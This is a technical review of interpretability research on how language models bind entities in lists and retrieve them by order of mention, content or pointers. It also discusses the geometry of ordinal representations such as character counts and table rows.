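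| Edit | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |
| Query | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Query and keys together | −0.12 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as expected. Shifting the query multiplies the ratio by about 14, shifting the keys multiplies it by about 8, and shifting both has almost no effect. Gemma-3-12B shows the same pattern, but the shifts are small (0.26 for the query and 0.29 for the keys).

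In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the query has no more effect than shifting it in a random direction, while shifting the keys multiplies the ratio by about 3. When both are shifted, the effects don't cancel. Llama-3.2-3B also responds to changes in the keys but not in the query. This doesn't fit easily with the idea of a simple match, particularly because Lee and colleagues found aligned queries and keys in the same Llama model.

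The two results don't directly contradict each other. Lee and colleagues edited keys, and editing keys also had an effect in the swap task. Their evidence about queries is the contrast and the plots, which show that queries vary with order but not that changing a query's order component redirects attention. The heads and tasks also differ, and a query that must account for a swap may represent the number in a way that an average misses. Still, the evidence that attention compares two order indexes is stronger for Gemma-2-9B than for Llama-3.1-8B.

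The swap task also shows that attention alone is an incomplete measure. When Oh and Demberg shifted only the keys of the box letters in Gemma-2-9B, attention moved clearly (1.92), but the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers barely changed (0.04). Shifting only the keys of the objects moved attention by 2.25 and the logit difference by 4.35. The answer in this task is an object, so attention to a letter may have little influence on it. In Lee and colleagues' prompts, the letter is the answer, which makes attention to it more informative, but they don't report how the answer changed.

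### Weighing order against content

Because the attention score is linear in the query, it is possible to divide it into parts. Lee and colleagues split the query into its order component, its content component and everything else:

q = q_order + q_content + q_rest

The dot product of each part of the query with a key gives that part's contribution to the score, and the three contributions add up to the full score. Separating them reveals some errors that the final attention weights can hide. In the example prompt, the order part wrongly favors one box and the content part wrongly favors another. A noticeable share of the score comes from neither the order part nor the content part.

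In that example, the head relies more on content than on order, but Lee and colleagues point out that this could be because the content component has a higher rank. It has at least three times as many dimensions, so it can capture more of the query, including things that have little to do with content. The same objection applies to the swaps, since exchanging ten coordinates changes more of a key than exchanging three. Comparisons with random directions of the same rank show that neither effect is trivial, but they don't make the two effects comparable.

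The split also depends on which component the researchers remove first, because any overlap between the two counts toward that one. They removed order first, so in this respect the split favors order.

The split also depends on which features people thought to look for. No contrast covered pointer-based retrieval, so a pointer to the answer would end up in the rest, or in one of the other components if it overlaps with them. Heads that attend to the right box on ordinary prompts could be using any method.

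Patching the whole vector at the last token gives a more direct comparison. In Enouen and Galhotra's patching tests, Llama-3.1-8B relied on order less, relative to content and pointers, than any other model with uniform RoPE. Results on the box task also leaned toward content. Even if content outweighs order in this head, the balance may well differ on other tasks or in a model such as Qwen2.5-72B.

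## Where the order signal blurs and what fills the gap

Most of the evidence for order-based retrieval comes from lists of fewer than ten groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the lists to 20 groups and found that order alone no longer predicts the answer for groups in the middle of the list.

They studied nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, and wrote ten tasks. One is the box task, with an object and a box in each group. The other nine have three entities per group. In the music task, for example, John performs rock music on the piano and Mary performs pop music on the guitar. The question names two entities from a group and asks for the third, such as what music Mary played on the guitar. All nine models did the box and music tasks, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten.

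The researchers patched the last token's vector, using pairs of prompts in which order, content and pointer each predict a different answer. In Gemma-2-2B, information about which group to read builds up at the last token in layers 16 to 18, so they patched at layer 18, the last layer before retrieval. They found the corresponding layer in each of the other models, and within a model it was the same for every task.

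### Strong ends and a weak middle

With 20 groups, if the patched vector carries the first or last order index, the model almost always returns the entity at that place in the original list. For indices in the middle, it does so only about 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. The share of order-based answers is therefore U-shaped across the list, and answers based on content and pointers make up much of the difference in the middle.

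The U-shape appeared in all nine models. Within the Qwen family, order became more effective as models grew. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers randomly mixed twelve phrasings within a list, such as "was left in" and "ended up in". It also depended little on which group the original question was about, so the weakness comes from the patched index rather than the prompt that receives it.

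To find out when the order signal weakens for the middle groups, the researchers tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on every list length from 3 to 20 groups. Order steadily lost influence over the middle groups as the lists grew. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of a 20-group list. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so at this scale the number of groups matters much more than the number of tokens.

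### Answers from the group next door

Many answers in the middle match none of the three methods, but they cluster around the patched order index and become rarer with distance from it. The index still gives an approximate position. If it points to the tenth group, for example, the model may answer with the entity from the ninth or eleventh.

Other experiments also produce near misses, including Dai and colleagues' edits along the order axis. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports a similar result for CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model trained on code. When the researchers removed a signal they call the exist-tag from the token of an object that the text puts into a box, about 80% of the resulting errors named the object one place away from the right one.

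Gur-Arieh and colleagues then ran PCA and trained linear probes on the vectors at the entity tokens and the last token, in lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to separate from the others, but the middle groups overlapped heavily, and more so in longer lists. The overlap also appears at the entity tokens, so it seems to start while the model processes the list. The index can still be readable despite overlap, since the probes that Enouen and Galhotra trained on small models recovered it in lists of 20 groups.

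Zhou offers a geometric explanation. In lists of eight facts, the typical vectors for neighboring facts get closer together as the list goes on. The last two were 44% as far apart as the first two in Qwen2.5-7B, 25% in Llama-3.1-8B and 13% in Gemma-3-4B.

Suppose that the last token's vector is the typical vector for a fact plus random noise, and that the model reads the fact whose typical vector is nearest. If the nearest neighbor lies at a distance d, the noise causes a mix-up when it carries the vector more than d/2 toward that neighbor. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each direction, the chance of this is

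- 2% if d = 4σ
- 16% if d = 2σ
- 31% if d = σ

A fact with a neighbor at that distance on each side runs roughly twice the risk.

The edits that move a question from one fact to another behave as this account predicts. Within each model, the distance to the nearest neighbor accounted for 82% of the variation in how often an edit reached the intended fact. The edits also worked less well in longer lists:

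| Facts in the list | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.6% | 48.4% | 20.1% |
| 6 | 50.4% | 30.2% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 21.1% | 7.2% |

The models could still answer questions about these lists. When Zhou gave them the vector from a real question about the intended fact, success stayed high at every list length.

The first fact was the easiest to reach, at 82% to 95% in Qwen. Success then fell toward the middle and rose again at the last fact in eight of the nine combinations of model and length, usually only slightly. The spacing explains the high start of the U better than the rise at its end. Having a neighbor on only one side helps the last fact, but that neighbor is very close. In the lists of 20 groups, the signal was about as sharp at the end as at the start, so something else may mark the end of a list.

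### Why the target's place in its group matters

When order of mention fails to identify an entity in the middle of the context, the model can use either content or a pointer to retrieve it, depending on the entity's position within its group.

Content-based retrieval works only if the target comes after a query entity, as in "Tim loves tea" when the question is what Tim loves. If the question is who loves tea, the target comes first, and the model needs a pointer instead. With three entities in a group, the target can also come between the other two. In "John performed rock music on the piano", both methods can retrieve "rock" when the question names John and the piano, because "John" comes before "rock" and "piano" comes after it.

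In the middle of the list, the model answered mainly by using pointers when the target came first in its group, mainly by using content when it came last, and by using both when it came between the other two. Enouen and Galhotra later found the same pattern in a larger set of models.

In the earlier test with the absent word "cod", the pointer had no target, so the model relied on order of mention instead. Its answers were scattered around the patched index, as before. The same happened when the counterfactual question named someone who doesn't appear in the original prompt, so the content signal had nothing to match. The blurred order signal is therefore present even when another signal normally decides the answer.

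Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a second test to confirm that the patched vector held a pointer, which the model must follow to a token, rather than the finished answer. They patched the last token's vector in Gemma-2-2B and blocked that token from attending to the word the pointer should lead to. The model no longer output the word, although it was in the prompt. When they patched one layer later and blocked attention from there on, the model output the word every time.

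### Blocking the route

The same technique shows how the signals travel. Each row of this table gives Gemma-2-2B's accuracy when one set of tokens can't attend to another. "Query word" means the query entity's token in the question.

| What the researchers blocked | Layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 98% |
| Last token to the query word | 11–16 | 37% |
| Last token to the query word and the token after it | 11–16 | 8% |
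| Target first: query word to its earlier mention and the token after that | 8–12 | 6% |
| Target last: query word to the answer's token | All | 86% |
| Target last: query word to all entity tokens | All | 90% |

The first rows show that the information reaches the last token through the query word, as in the circuits that Prakash and colleagues traced. Some of it also passes through the token after it, which only relays what it reads from the query word. Blocking only the last token's access to this relay token lowered the result by one percentage point, while blocking both tokens' access to the query word left 6%.

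The other rows separate the two kinds of question. If the target comes first in its group, the query word has to read its earlier mention in the list, where the pointer is. If the target comes last, the query word can supply the content signal by itself, and cutting it off from the list does little harm. (The broader block hurt less than the narrower one, so differences of a few points probably mean little.)

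In the last row, the query word can't attend to any entity in the list, so it can't get the order index from them, yet the model still finds the answer 90% of the time. Unless a comma or some other token supplies the index, the model can usually answer this kind of question from content alone.

The 6% for the other kind is harder to interpret, because an order index would have to take the same path as the pointer. In Llama-7B, the position detectors that Prakash and colleagues found work on that path and seem to carry the group's position. Blocking the path in Gemma-2-2B would cut off both signals, so the result shows that the path is necessary but not which signal the model used.

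The signals also take effect at different layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the entity tokens in the list to change one signal at a time. To change only the order signal, for instance, they used vectors from a prompt with the same two clauses in reverse. They found that order and content affect the answer in layers 12 to 19, while pointers affect it in layers 6 to 12. They attribute this difference to an extra step for pointers, since the model has to copy the pointer to the query word before using it at the last token.

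### Three signals in one formula

A patched vector carries all three signals, so the researchers examined how the signals combine. In one series of patches, the order signal indicated the sixth group, the pointer indicated the fourteenth, and the content signal indicated each group in turn. The average logits had a broad peak around the sixth group and narrow peaks at the groups indicated by content and the pointer.

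The signals also affected one another. When content led to a group near the sixth, the content spike became taller and the hill became lower. When content led to a group near the fourteenth, the pointer suppressed the content spike.

To describe this pattern, let p, c and r be the places that order, content and the pointer lead to, in a list of n groups. The formula that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted gives the candidate in group i this logit:

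logit(i) = w · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + a(c) · [i = c] + b(r) · [i = r]

N is the bell curve of a normal distribution, with its center at p and a standard deviation of σ(p). Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so content and the pointer each add a single spike. The width of the hill varies with place:

σ(p) = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ

A softmax then turns the 20 logits into probabilities. The fit has 44 adjustable numbers: w, α, β, γ, and two spike heights at each of the 20 places, one for content and one for the pointer.

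A bell curve always encloses the same area, so a wider curve is also lower. The peak of N is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.10 with a standard deviation of 4. In the formula, the standard deviation therefore sets both how imprecise and how weak the order signal is in the middle.

To fit these numbers, the researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, c and r and averaged the probabilities. That is 1.2 million patches for one model, one task and one target position. They fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations, used some of the rest to decide when to stop fitting, and tested the formula on the others.

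For Gemma-2-2B on the music task, with the target in the middle of its group, the fitted hill is narrow at the start of the list, widest in the middle and narrower again at the end. The spikes are lowest at the start, level through the middle and higher at the end.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe content and pointers as compensating for the weak order signal. The formula suggests a simpler reading, in which the model doesn't have to switch methods in the middle of a list. The height of the content spike depends on the position that content points to, not on the order index. The spikes are always present, and they decide the answer wherever the order signal's hill is too low to outweigh them.

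Gur-Arieh and colleagues report high accuracy even for long lists because order, content and the pointer all lead to the same group on an ordinary prompt. Suppose that order alone gives the tenth group a logit of 2.0 and its neighbors 1.8, which makes the tenth only 1.2 times as likely as either neighbor. If content adds 4 to the tenth group's logit, it becomes 67 times as likely. When the researchers' patches made order and one of the other two signals indicate the same answer, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that answer.

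### How much of the answer is order?

To score the formula, the researchers compared its predicted probabilities P with the observed ones Q. Let M be the average of the two distributions. The score is the Jensen–Shannon similarity:

similarity = 1 − ½ KL(P‖M) − ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P · log₂(P/M) over the 20 groups. The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The score measures how alike two distributions are, so 0.95 doesn't mean the formula gets 95% of the answers right.

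The table shows the scores for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, by the target's place in its group.

| Signals in the formula | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, order as a single spike | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Order and pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Order and content | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Content and pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Order alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
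| Pointer alone | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Content alone | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Order alone, as a single spike | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. When the researchers replaced the bell curve with the order signal they had measured, the result was 0.96 to 0.98, so using the bell curve loses very little in this model. Leaving out content makes almost no difference when the target comes first, and leaving out the pointer makes little difference when the target comes last, as expected from the direction of attention.

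The researchers emphasize a different comparison. Treating order as a single spike at the patched index, which they call the prevailing view, averages 0.44, worse than the 0.50 average for a uniform guess. Taken alone, this comparison makes order look almost useless.

But the score for a single spike ignores near misses. If the prediction puts everything on one group, and the model gives that group a probability of x, the similarity reduces to

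½ [(1 + x) log₂(1 + x) − x log₂ x]

The score depends only on x. A score of 0.44 corresponds to an x of about 24%, and it would be the same whether the model put the other 76% on the neighboring groups or scattered it over the whole list. A uniform guess can score higher because it gets partial credit everywhere.

When the order signal is allowed to be wide, order alone scores 0.69 to 0.84. It outscores each of the other two signals at every target position, which makes it the most informative single signal in this test. It also outscores content and the pointer combined, by a margin that ranges from slight to clear. But it scores well below the full formula, so the model doesn't retrieve by order alone.

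Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the fit with a sports task and with Qwen2.5-7B. The ranges cover the three target positions.

| Model and task | All three signals | Order alone | Content and pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, music | 0.94–0.96 | 0.69–0.84 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sports | 0.93–0.95 | 0.68–0.79 | 0.67–0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, music | 0.92–0.94 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sports | 0.92–0.95 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.61–0.66 |

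The evidence that models retrieve entities mainly by order is good for Qwen2.5-7B and weak for Gemma-2-2B. When the target comes first in its group, the pointer matters about as much as order in Gemma. Removing the pointer from the formula lowers the music score by 0.26, and removing order lowers it by 0.28. In Qwen, the corresponding losses are 0.08 and 0.32.

In Gemma, the ranking also depends on which version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence is used. The two versions differ in which distribution comes first. On the music task, order alone ranks above the other two signals at every target position under one version, but content and the pointer rank higher under the other when the target comes first or last.

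Counting answers instead of comparing distributions leads to a similar conclusion. In Enouen and Galhotra's patching tests on the same nine models, the entity at exactly the patched index accounted for 24% to 46% of answers, content and pointers together accounted for 25% to 44%, and 22% to 36% matched no method. In Gemma-2-2B, the shares were 26%, 41% and 31%.

If every unexplained answer were a near miss by order, order would account for more than half of the answers in each of the nine models, from 52% in Llama-3.1-8B to 69% in Qwen2.5-7B. These percentages are upper limits, because some of the unexplained answers must have other causes. Whether a model retrieves mainly by order therefore depends largely on whether an answer from an adjacent group counts as a success or a failure for order.

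All of these figures have two limits. First, the prompts put the three signals in conflict, which ordinary prompts don't do. The figures therefore show which signal prevails when they disagree, and an overridden signal may still contribute when all three agree. Second, the fit uses averages over many patches. A wide hill in the average could mean that the model spreads probability over neighboring groups every time, or that it strongly favors one group each time but is often one or two places off.

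### Spreading the list over 10,000 tokens

The lists in these experiments contain little besides the entities. To make them more like ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences with nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted them between the groups. They tested Gemma-2-2B on the box task with up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, or about 10,000 tokens in total.

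The balance among the three methods stayed about the same as the prompt grew to ten times its original length. With still more filler, content lost influence, while order-based and unexplained answers became slightly more common. The unexplained answers still centered on the patched index but spread more widely around it. At 10,000 tokens, order carried almost no information in the first half of the list, except for the first group, but the order signal remained stronger in the second half.

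The model was therefore relying less on its precise signal just as its imprecise one got worse. The researchers suggest that this might explain why language models often fail to use facts from the middle of a long prompt, a well-known weakness. However, the test used one small model and tracked which signal a patch transfers. It didn't show that the facts a model loses are those whose order signal has faded. The pattern also doesn't quite match the usual weakness, which is greatest in the middle. At 10,000 tokens, the signal was already poor from the second group onward. Zhou similarly suggests that crowded vectors might be connected to lost facts.

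*Lost in the Middle* (2025), a paper named after the effect, attributes it to the demands of training rather than to a true loss of information over long contexts. In its experiments, models trained on tasks that require recalling information from far back favored the start of a text, and models trained on tasks that emphasize recent information favored the end. Training on both produced the familiar dip in between. The two explanations could both be partly right, because training might produce the dip by teaching the model an order code that is sharp at the ends and vague in the middle. But a model could also favor the ends for reasons unrelated to binding. For example, the paper links the advantage of the start to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the beginning of a prompt, that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

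## Whether the order code is a straight line

Dai and colleagues found an axis along which the order index rises, and edits along it moved the model's answer down the list. This suggests a code like a ruler, with one evenly spaced mark for each group. Researchers call such codes linear, but the word covers three different claims. If μ(k) is the typical vector for group k, they are:

- **Readable order:** a linear map recovers the place, so w · μ(k) + b ≈ k for some vector w and number b.
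- **One direction:** the typical vectors lie on a straight line, so μ(k) = m + f(k)u, where m is a fixed starting point, u is a fixed direction and f(k) rises with k.
- **Equal steps:** neighbors on that line are also the same distance apart, so μ(k + 1) − μ(k) is the same for every k.

There is strong evidence that the order of mention can be read from the code. A single direction approximates the code roughly, but the evidence is against equal steps between positions, which the code would need to work like a ruler.

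### A near-perfect fit with poor accuracy

In lists of seven, a regression on a single direction predicted the order index almost perfectly. In lists of 20, the middle groups overlapped heavily. A made-up example shows that both findings can be true of the same kind of code, even though they seem to conflict.

Suppose that the items of a list lie evenly along a line of length 6, and that each observed vector is off by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in place that a regression explains. Here it is

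R² = variance of the items' positions / (variance of the items' positions + variance of the noise)

With 7 items, this is 4 / (4 + 0.25), or 0.94. With 20 items on the same line, it is 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.25), or 0.93. The value barely changes because the regression measures errors against the length of the whole list.

Suppose the model retrieves the item nearest to the noisy vector. With 7 items, neighbors are 1 apart, so the model retrieves an item in the middle correctly as long as the noise stays below 0.5 in both directions, which happens 68% of the time. With 20 items, neighbors are 0.32 apart, and the noise has to stay below 0.16. An item at either end has a neighbor on only one side, so only noise in that direction can cause a mistake.

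| Invented arrangement | R² | Right in the middle | Right at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 items on a line | 0.94 | 68% | 84% |
| 20 items on a line | 0.93 | 25% | 62% |
| 20 items on a half circle of the same width | 0.93 | 38% | 69% |

In the middle of the 20-item line, the choice is within one place of the right item about 66% of the time, so most mistakes are close to the right item. Items at the ends do better because they have a neighbor on only one side, but that would explain an accuracy of only 62%. In the lists of 20 groups that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, the first and last order indexes almost always led to the right entity, so the groups at the ends must also have more space around them or some extra marker.

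In the last row, the line bends into a half circle with a radius of 3. No item is farther from the center than the ends of the line were, but the path is now 9.4 long instead of 6, so neighboring items are farther apart. Retrieval improves, but R² is still 0.93. Even the best single direction through this half circle would have an R² of 0.98 without noise, so we can't use a near-perfect linear fit to distinguish a straight code from a strongly bent one.

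### One direction or several

In very short lists, a linear map can almost always recover the order. Zhou plots the typical vectors for four facts in three dimensions, where they form the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear map can assign any four numbers to those corners, so it could recover a scrambled order such as 3, 1, 4, 2 as well as it recovers 1, 2, 3, 4. Dai and colleagues found seven groups in sequence along one direction, which is better evidence of an ordered code because seven arbitrary points would rarely line up like that.

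Being able to read the order from a model's vectors also doesn't mean that the model is using it. In the early layers of Zhou's models, the order of the queried fact could already be read from the last token's vector. But at those layers, even replacing that whole vector with the one from a question about another fact had no effect on the answer.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai and colleagues later varied the labels instead of the list. They described three entities with four relations each, such as the cities where a person was born and now lives, and trained a regression to predict the positions of the entity and the relation from the answer's vector. The regression scored only slightly lower when they replaced the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 with unevenly spaced ones, such as 1, 3, 9, 27 or 1, 5, 30, 100. They conclude that the model encodes the order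 and not the exact numbers.

This result counts against the four relations being evenly spaced along a line, because a regression could then reach an R² of at most 0.84 for the labels 1, 3, 9, 27. It doesn't rule out a single direction, since a line with suitably uneven gaps could reach 0.96 for both those labels and the ordinary ones. The readability of order is also limited because a map fitted to one kind of text can fail on another until the researchers correct for a shift between them.

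Feng and Steinhardt found more direct evidence against a single direction by testing a grid of artificial binding tags, which they made by combining two differences. If the order code were a straight line, the two differences would be parallel, and many combinations far apart on the grid would give the same tag. But the model reliably told such tags apart. The order component that Lee and colleagues isolated in attention also had rank 2 or 3, and the three directions that Zhou measured did not capture between a third and two thirds of what changes with the question.

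The evidence is weakest for the idea that the order code moves in equal steps. Zhou's typical vectors get closer together as the list goes on, and when Dai and colleagues edited in equal steps, the model sometimes skipped or repeated an object. Zhou did find that the vectors for moving between facts add up. The change from the first fact to the second plus the change from the second to the third points in almost exactly the same direction as the change from the first to the third (cosine similarity 0.97 to 0.99). This would be true of any set of fixed points, however uneven or bent their arrangement, so it shows that the points are stable across lists but not that the steps are equal.

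The order code may also be straight in the question but curved in the list. In the lookup that needed two dimensions, the queries for item t were (t, 1), which lie evenly spaced on a straight line. Only the keys, (i, −i²/2), had to curve. Dai and colleagues edited the queried word and Zhou edited the last token, both on the query side, so even a perfectly straight code there would not show how the model encodes order on the words in the list.

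### A line for comparing and a curve for identifying

Edits along one direction can also work on a curved code. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a tiny attention model to read up to 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and report the largest so far. The model has to compare the numbers and also identify which one is largest. It learned a vector for each number and was right more than 99.9% of the time.

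The vectors lie on a curve stretched along one main direction, which accounts for 70% of their variance. Position along this direction rises almost steadily with the number. Replacing only this part of one number's vector with the same part from a larger number made the model treat the original number as if it were as large as the other one at 40% of the positions where the change should have mattered. The model reported the larger number less than 1% of the time. Replacing everything except this part made the model report the larger number in 92% of cases, but changed its comparisons in fewer than 3%.

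So the straight part of the code mostly serves comparison, and the rest mostly identifies the number. There is a mathematical reason for this. The most efficient arrangement for comparison puts all the vectors on one ray from the origin, with larger numbers farther out. But a simple linear output layer would always output the same number for these vectors, because it responds to a vector's direction and they all point the same way. Identifying the number doesn't require a curve, since a line that misses the origin would also work. A similar curve appeared even with a modified output layer that could have used a ray, so the curve might come from the data.

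Retrieving the fourth entity is closer to naming a number than to finding the largest one. If language models divide the work in a similar way, the parts of the order code outside its main axis could matter more for retrieval than their size suggests. The edits by Dai and colleagues don't settle this, because they changed the main axis and also set the second coordinate to a fixed value.

In the small model, a linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the direction the model uses for comparison. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't establish what the model uses a direction for. They caution that their results come from a minimal model and don't show how common this division is in larger ones.

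### Character counts on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the most detailed map of an ordered code in a large language model. They trained a linear probe to predict how many characters the current line contains, with an R² of 0.985. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, a probe with that R² would still have a typical error of about five characters.

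They then averaged the vectors for each of the 150 counts. The averages form a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, and it takes six directions to cover 95% of their variance. The curve is one-dimensional in the sense that a single number, the count, specifies a point on it, but it is far from straight. When the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, changing only those six directions, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

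Gurnee and colleagues give a reason why the count vectors bend in a way that resembles the half circle. If the vectors lay on a straight ray with a fixed gap between neighbors, those for high counts would be extremely long. Transformers also normalize vectors before using them, which removes differences in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and neighbors can still be far enough apart. Giving each count its own direction would separate them even better but would take 150 directions.

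When a curve is packed into a few directions, the similarity between two counts falls with distance, becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced these ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbors and repelled all the others. Ripples in an order code could make a model confuse groups that are far apart. The results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues show no obvious sign of this, since their models wrongly chose a group less often the farther it was from the patched index. That fits a code with only two or three dimensions, because the ripples in the simulation were weaker in fewer dimensions.

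Two other findings about character counting have parallels in entity order. Haiku has ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, and the ranges widen as the counts rise, so it represents high counts less precisely, much as later facts lie closer together in Zhou's measurements. Haiku also tracks how many characters remain on the line. Two directions cover 92% of the variance over this shorter range, which runs up to about 40. A list of 20 groups might not need more than two directions either.

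Several attention heads together produce the curve. In the first layer, each important head's output lies nearly along a straight line, but the sum of these outputs curves. Heads in the next layer sharpen the curve. An order index could get its shape in the same way.

### Brackets, tables and indentation

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether the findings about character counts extend to other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each quantity, they averaged the vectors for each value, then used PCA to count the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages. They also trained linear probes.

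| Quantity | Values | Directions needed | Best probe score on new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column in a table | 0–8 | 1 | 98–99.6% |
| Depth of nested brackets | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% |
| Row in a table | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% |
| Size of a number, by powers of ten | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar propose that these differences depend on how the model computes each quantity. When it can compute the quantity from the token itself, as they say it does for brackets and table columns, they find a clean one-dimensional code that is present from the start. When it has to gather information from other positions, as for rows and indentation, attention heads build a code with more dimensions. Numeric size, which depends on meaning, has no coherent shape, and the average vectors show no clear order.

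Entity order is one of the quantities that a model has to gather across positions, because the word "stone" alone doesn't show where the stone comes in the order of mention. The closest comparison is a table row's number, which also requires counting what came earlier. Neither Bassi and Tomar nor Gurnee and colleagues measured entity order, but if the rule holds, it should take up about two to four directions, which agrees with the two or three that Lee and colleagues found.

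There are good reasons to doubt the rule. Bracket depth and table column aren't really local, because a closing bracket looks the same at depth 2 and depth 5, so its depth depends on earlier brackets, and a table column depends on earlier separators. Character counts also depend on everything since the last line break, but they lie on a clean curve. Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves for table rows and columns.

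The number of directions is also a poor measure of a curve. Haiku's character count needs several directions even though it lies on a one-dimensional curve. A quantity that needs only one direction must be nearly straight or have an outlier. Bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B seems to have an outlier, since the average vector for depth 0 is far from the others, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One distant point can account for most of the variance even when the points don't form an ordered line. The bracket probe was at least 99% accurate on its training data but scored much lower on new tokens, which suggests that it had largely memorized the training data.

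The shape of an entity code also differs between models, which makes it even harder to predict. The code for table rows needs three or four directions in the Gemma models but only one in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. Attention heads can also change the shape, so the code a head compares can differ in shape from the one in the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that most strongly rearrange the indentation code keep its values in order, while those that rearrange the numeric code mostly scramble its values.

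Bassi and Tomar checked that the directions they found contain the relevant information by swapping the top three between tokens with different values. For table rows, this lowered probe accuracy by 58 to 69 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point for random directions. But they measured only the probe's accuracy, so it remains open whether the swap would change the model's own output.

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that digits, months and adjectives of size each had their own subspace in a pretrained language model, with no general direction for order. The months, which form a cycle, also fit a straight line poorly. These results are another reason not to assume that entity order has the same shape as other ordered quantities.

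## Beyond a fixed list of pairs

An index with one number per group is enough only if each group has one fact to look up. Suppose a text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The index "second" identifies Jose, but not which of his two cities to retrieve. The box task also avoids two other complications, because the boxes never change their contents and the text puts its entities in an order, which an image doesn't do.

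### A grid of entities and relations

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai and colleagues propose that a model stores each fact with two order indexes, one for the entity and one for the relation. Berlin would have the indexes [2, 2], because it belongs to the second person and the second relation. Their texts each describe three entities with four relations per entity, for twelve attributes in total. The texts cover five domains, including people's jobs and the countries where products are made, designed, exported and banned. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote the facts as short stories, 1,000 per domain, so the wording varies.

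The researchers took the vector of each attribute, such as "Berlin", at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and used partial least squares to find the directions that best track both indexes. This gave a matrix W that reduces a vector h of 4,096 coordinates to a shorter vector Wh. Two to five coordinates were enough for a near-perfect fit. Plotted on the first two coordinates, the attributes form a rough grid, with the entities in order along one direction and the relations in order along the other.

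To find out whether the model uses this grid, Dai and colleagues spread 10,000 points over the plane and moved attributes toward them:

h* = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh)

Here p is the chosen point and Wh is the attribute's current position on the plane, so the bracket is the displacement from there to p, and α scales it. After each move, they asked a question whose answer was the moved attribute and recorded that attribute's logit. They did this for the attributes in 50 texts.

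The question, "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", doesn't name the relation, so the model has to work out that Sean lives in Perm and find the matching fact about Jose. If the question ended with "Jose is now living in", the model could simply look for similar words in the text.

Each attribute's logit was highest inside one region of the plane and fell smoothly toward the region's edge. The regions form cells, one for each pair of indexes. In some domains a few cells are missing from the map, which the researchers attribute to too few points, too few dimensions or badly chosen settings. These edits changed the facts in the text, unlike those in the 2024 study of boxes. Moving "Berlin" out of its cell made the model less likely to retrieve it.

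The researchers also shifted the relation index of "Perm" in the question by one step, which lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of Jose's city under the next relation. They propose that the model gets the relation index from the example and the entity index from "Jose", then combines them at the last token to specify a cell.

As a control, they compared two ways of disturbing the attributes:

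h* = h + αWᵀWh

h* = h + αRᵀWh

The first edit roughly stretches the grid, which pushes attributes out of their cells. The second adds the same amounts along random directions, the rows of R. As α grew, accuracy fell sharply under the first edit and hardly changed under the second. The grid's directions therefore matter more than arbitrary ones, but the test is weak because a few random directions out of 4,096 are unlikely to contain much that the model uses. A stronger control would use directions that vary as much as the grid's but are unrelated to order.

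### Whether the relation axis encodes order

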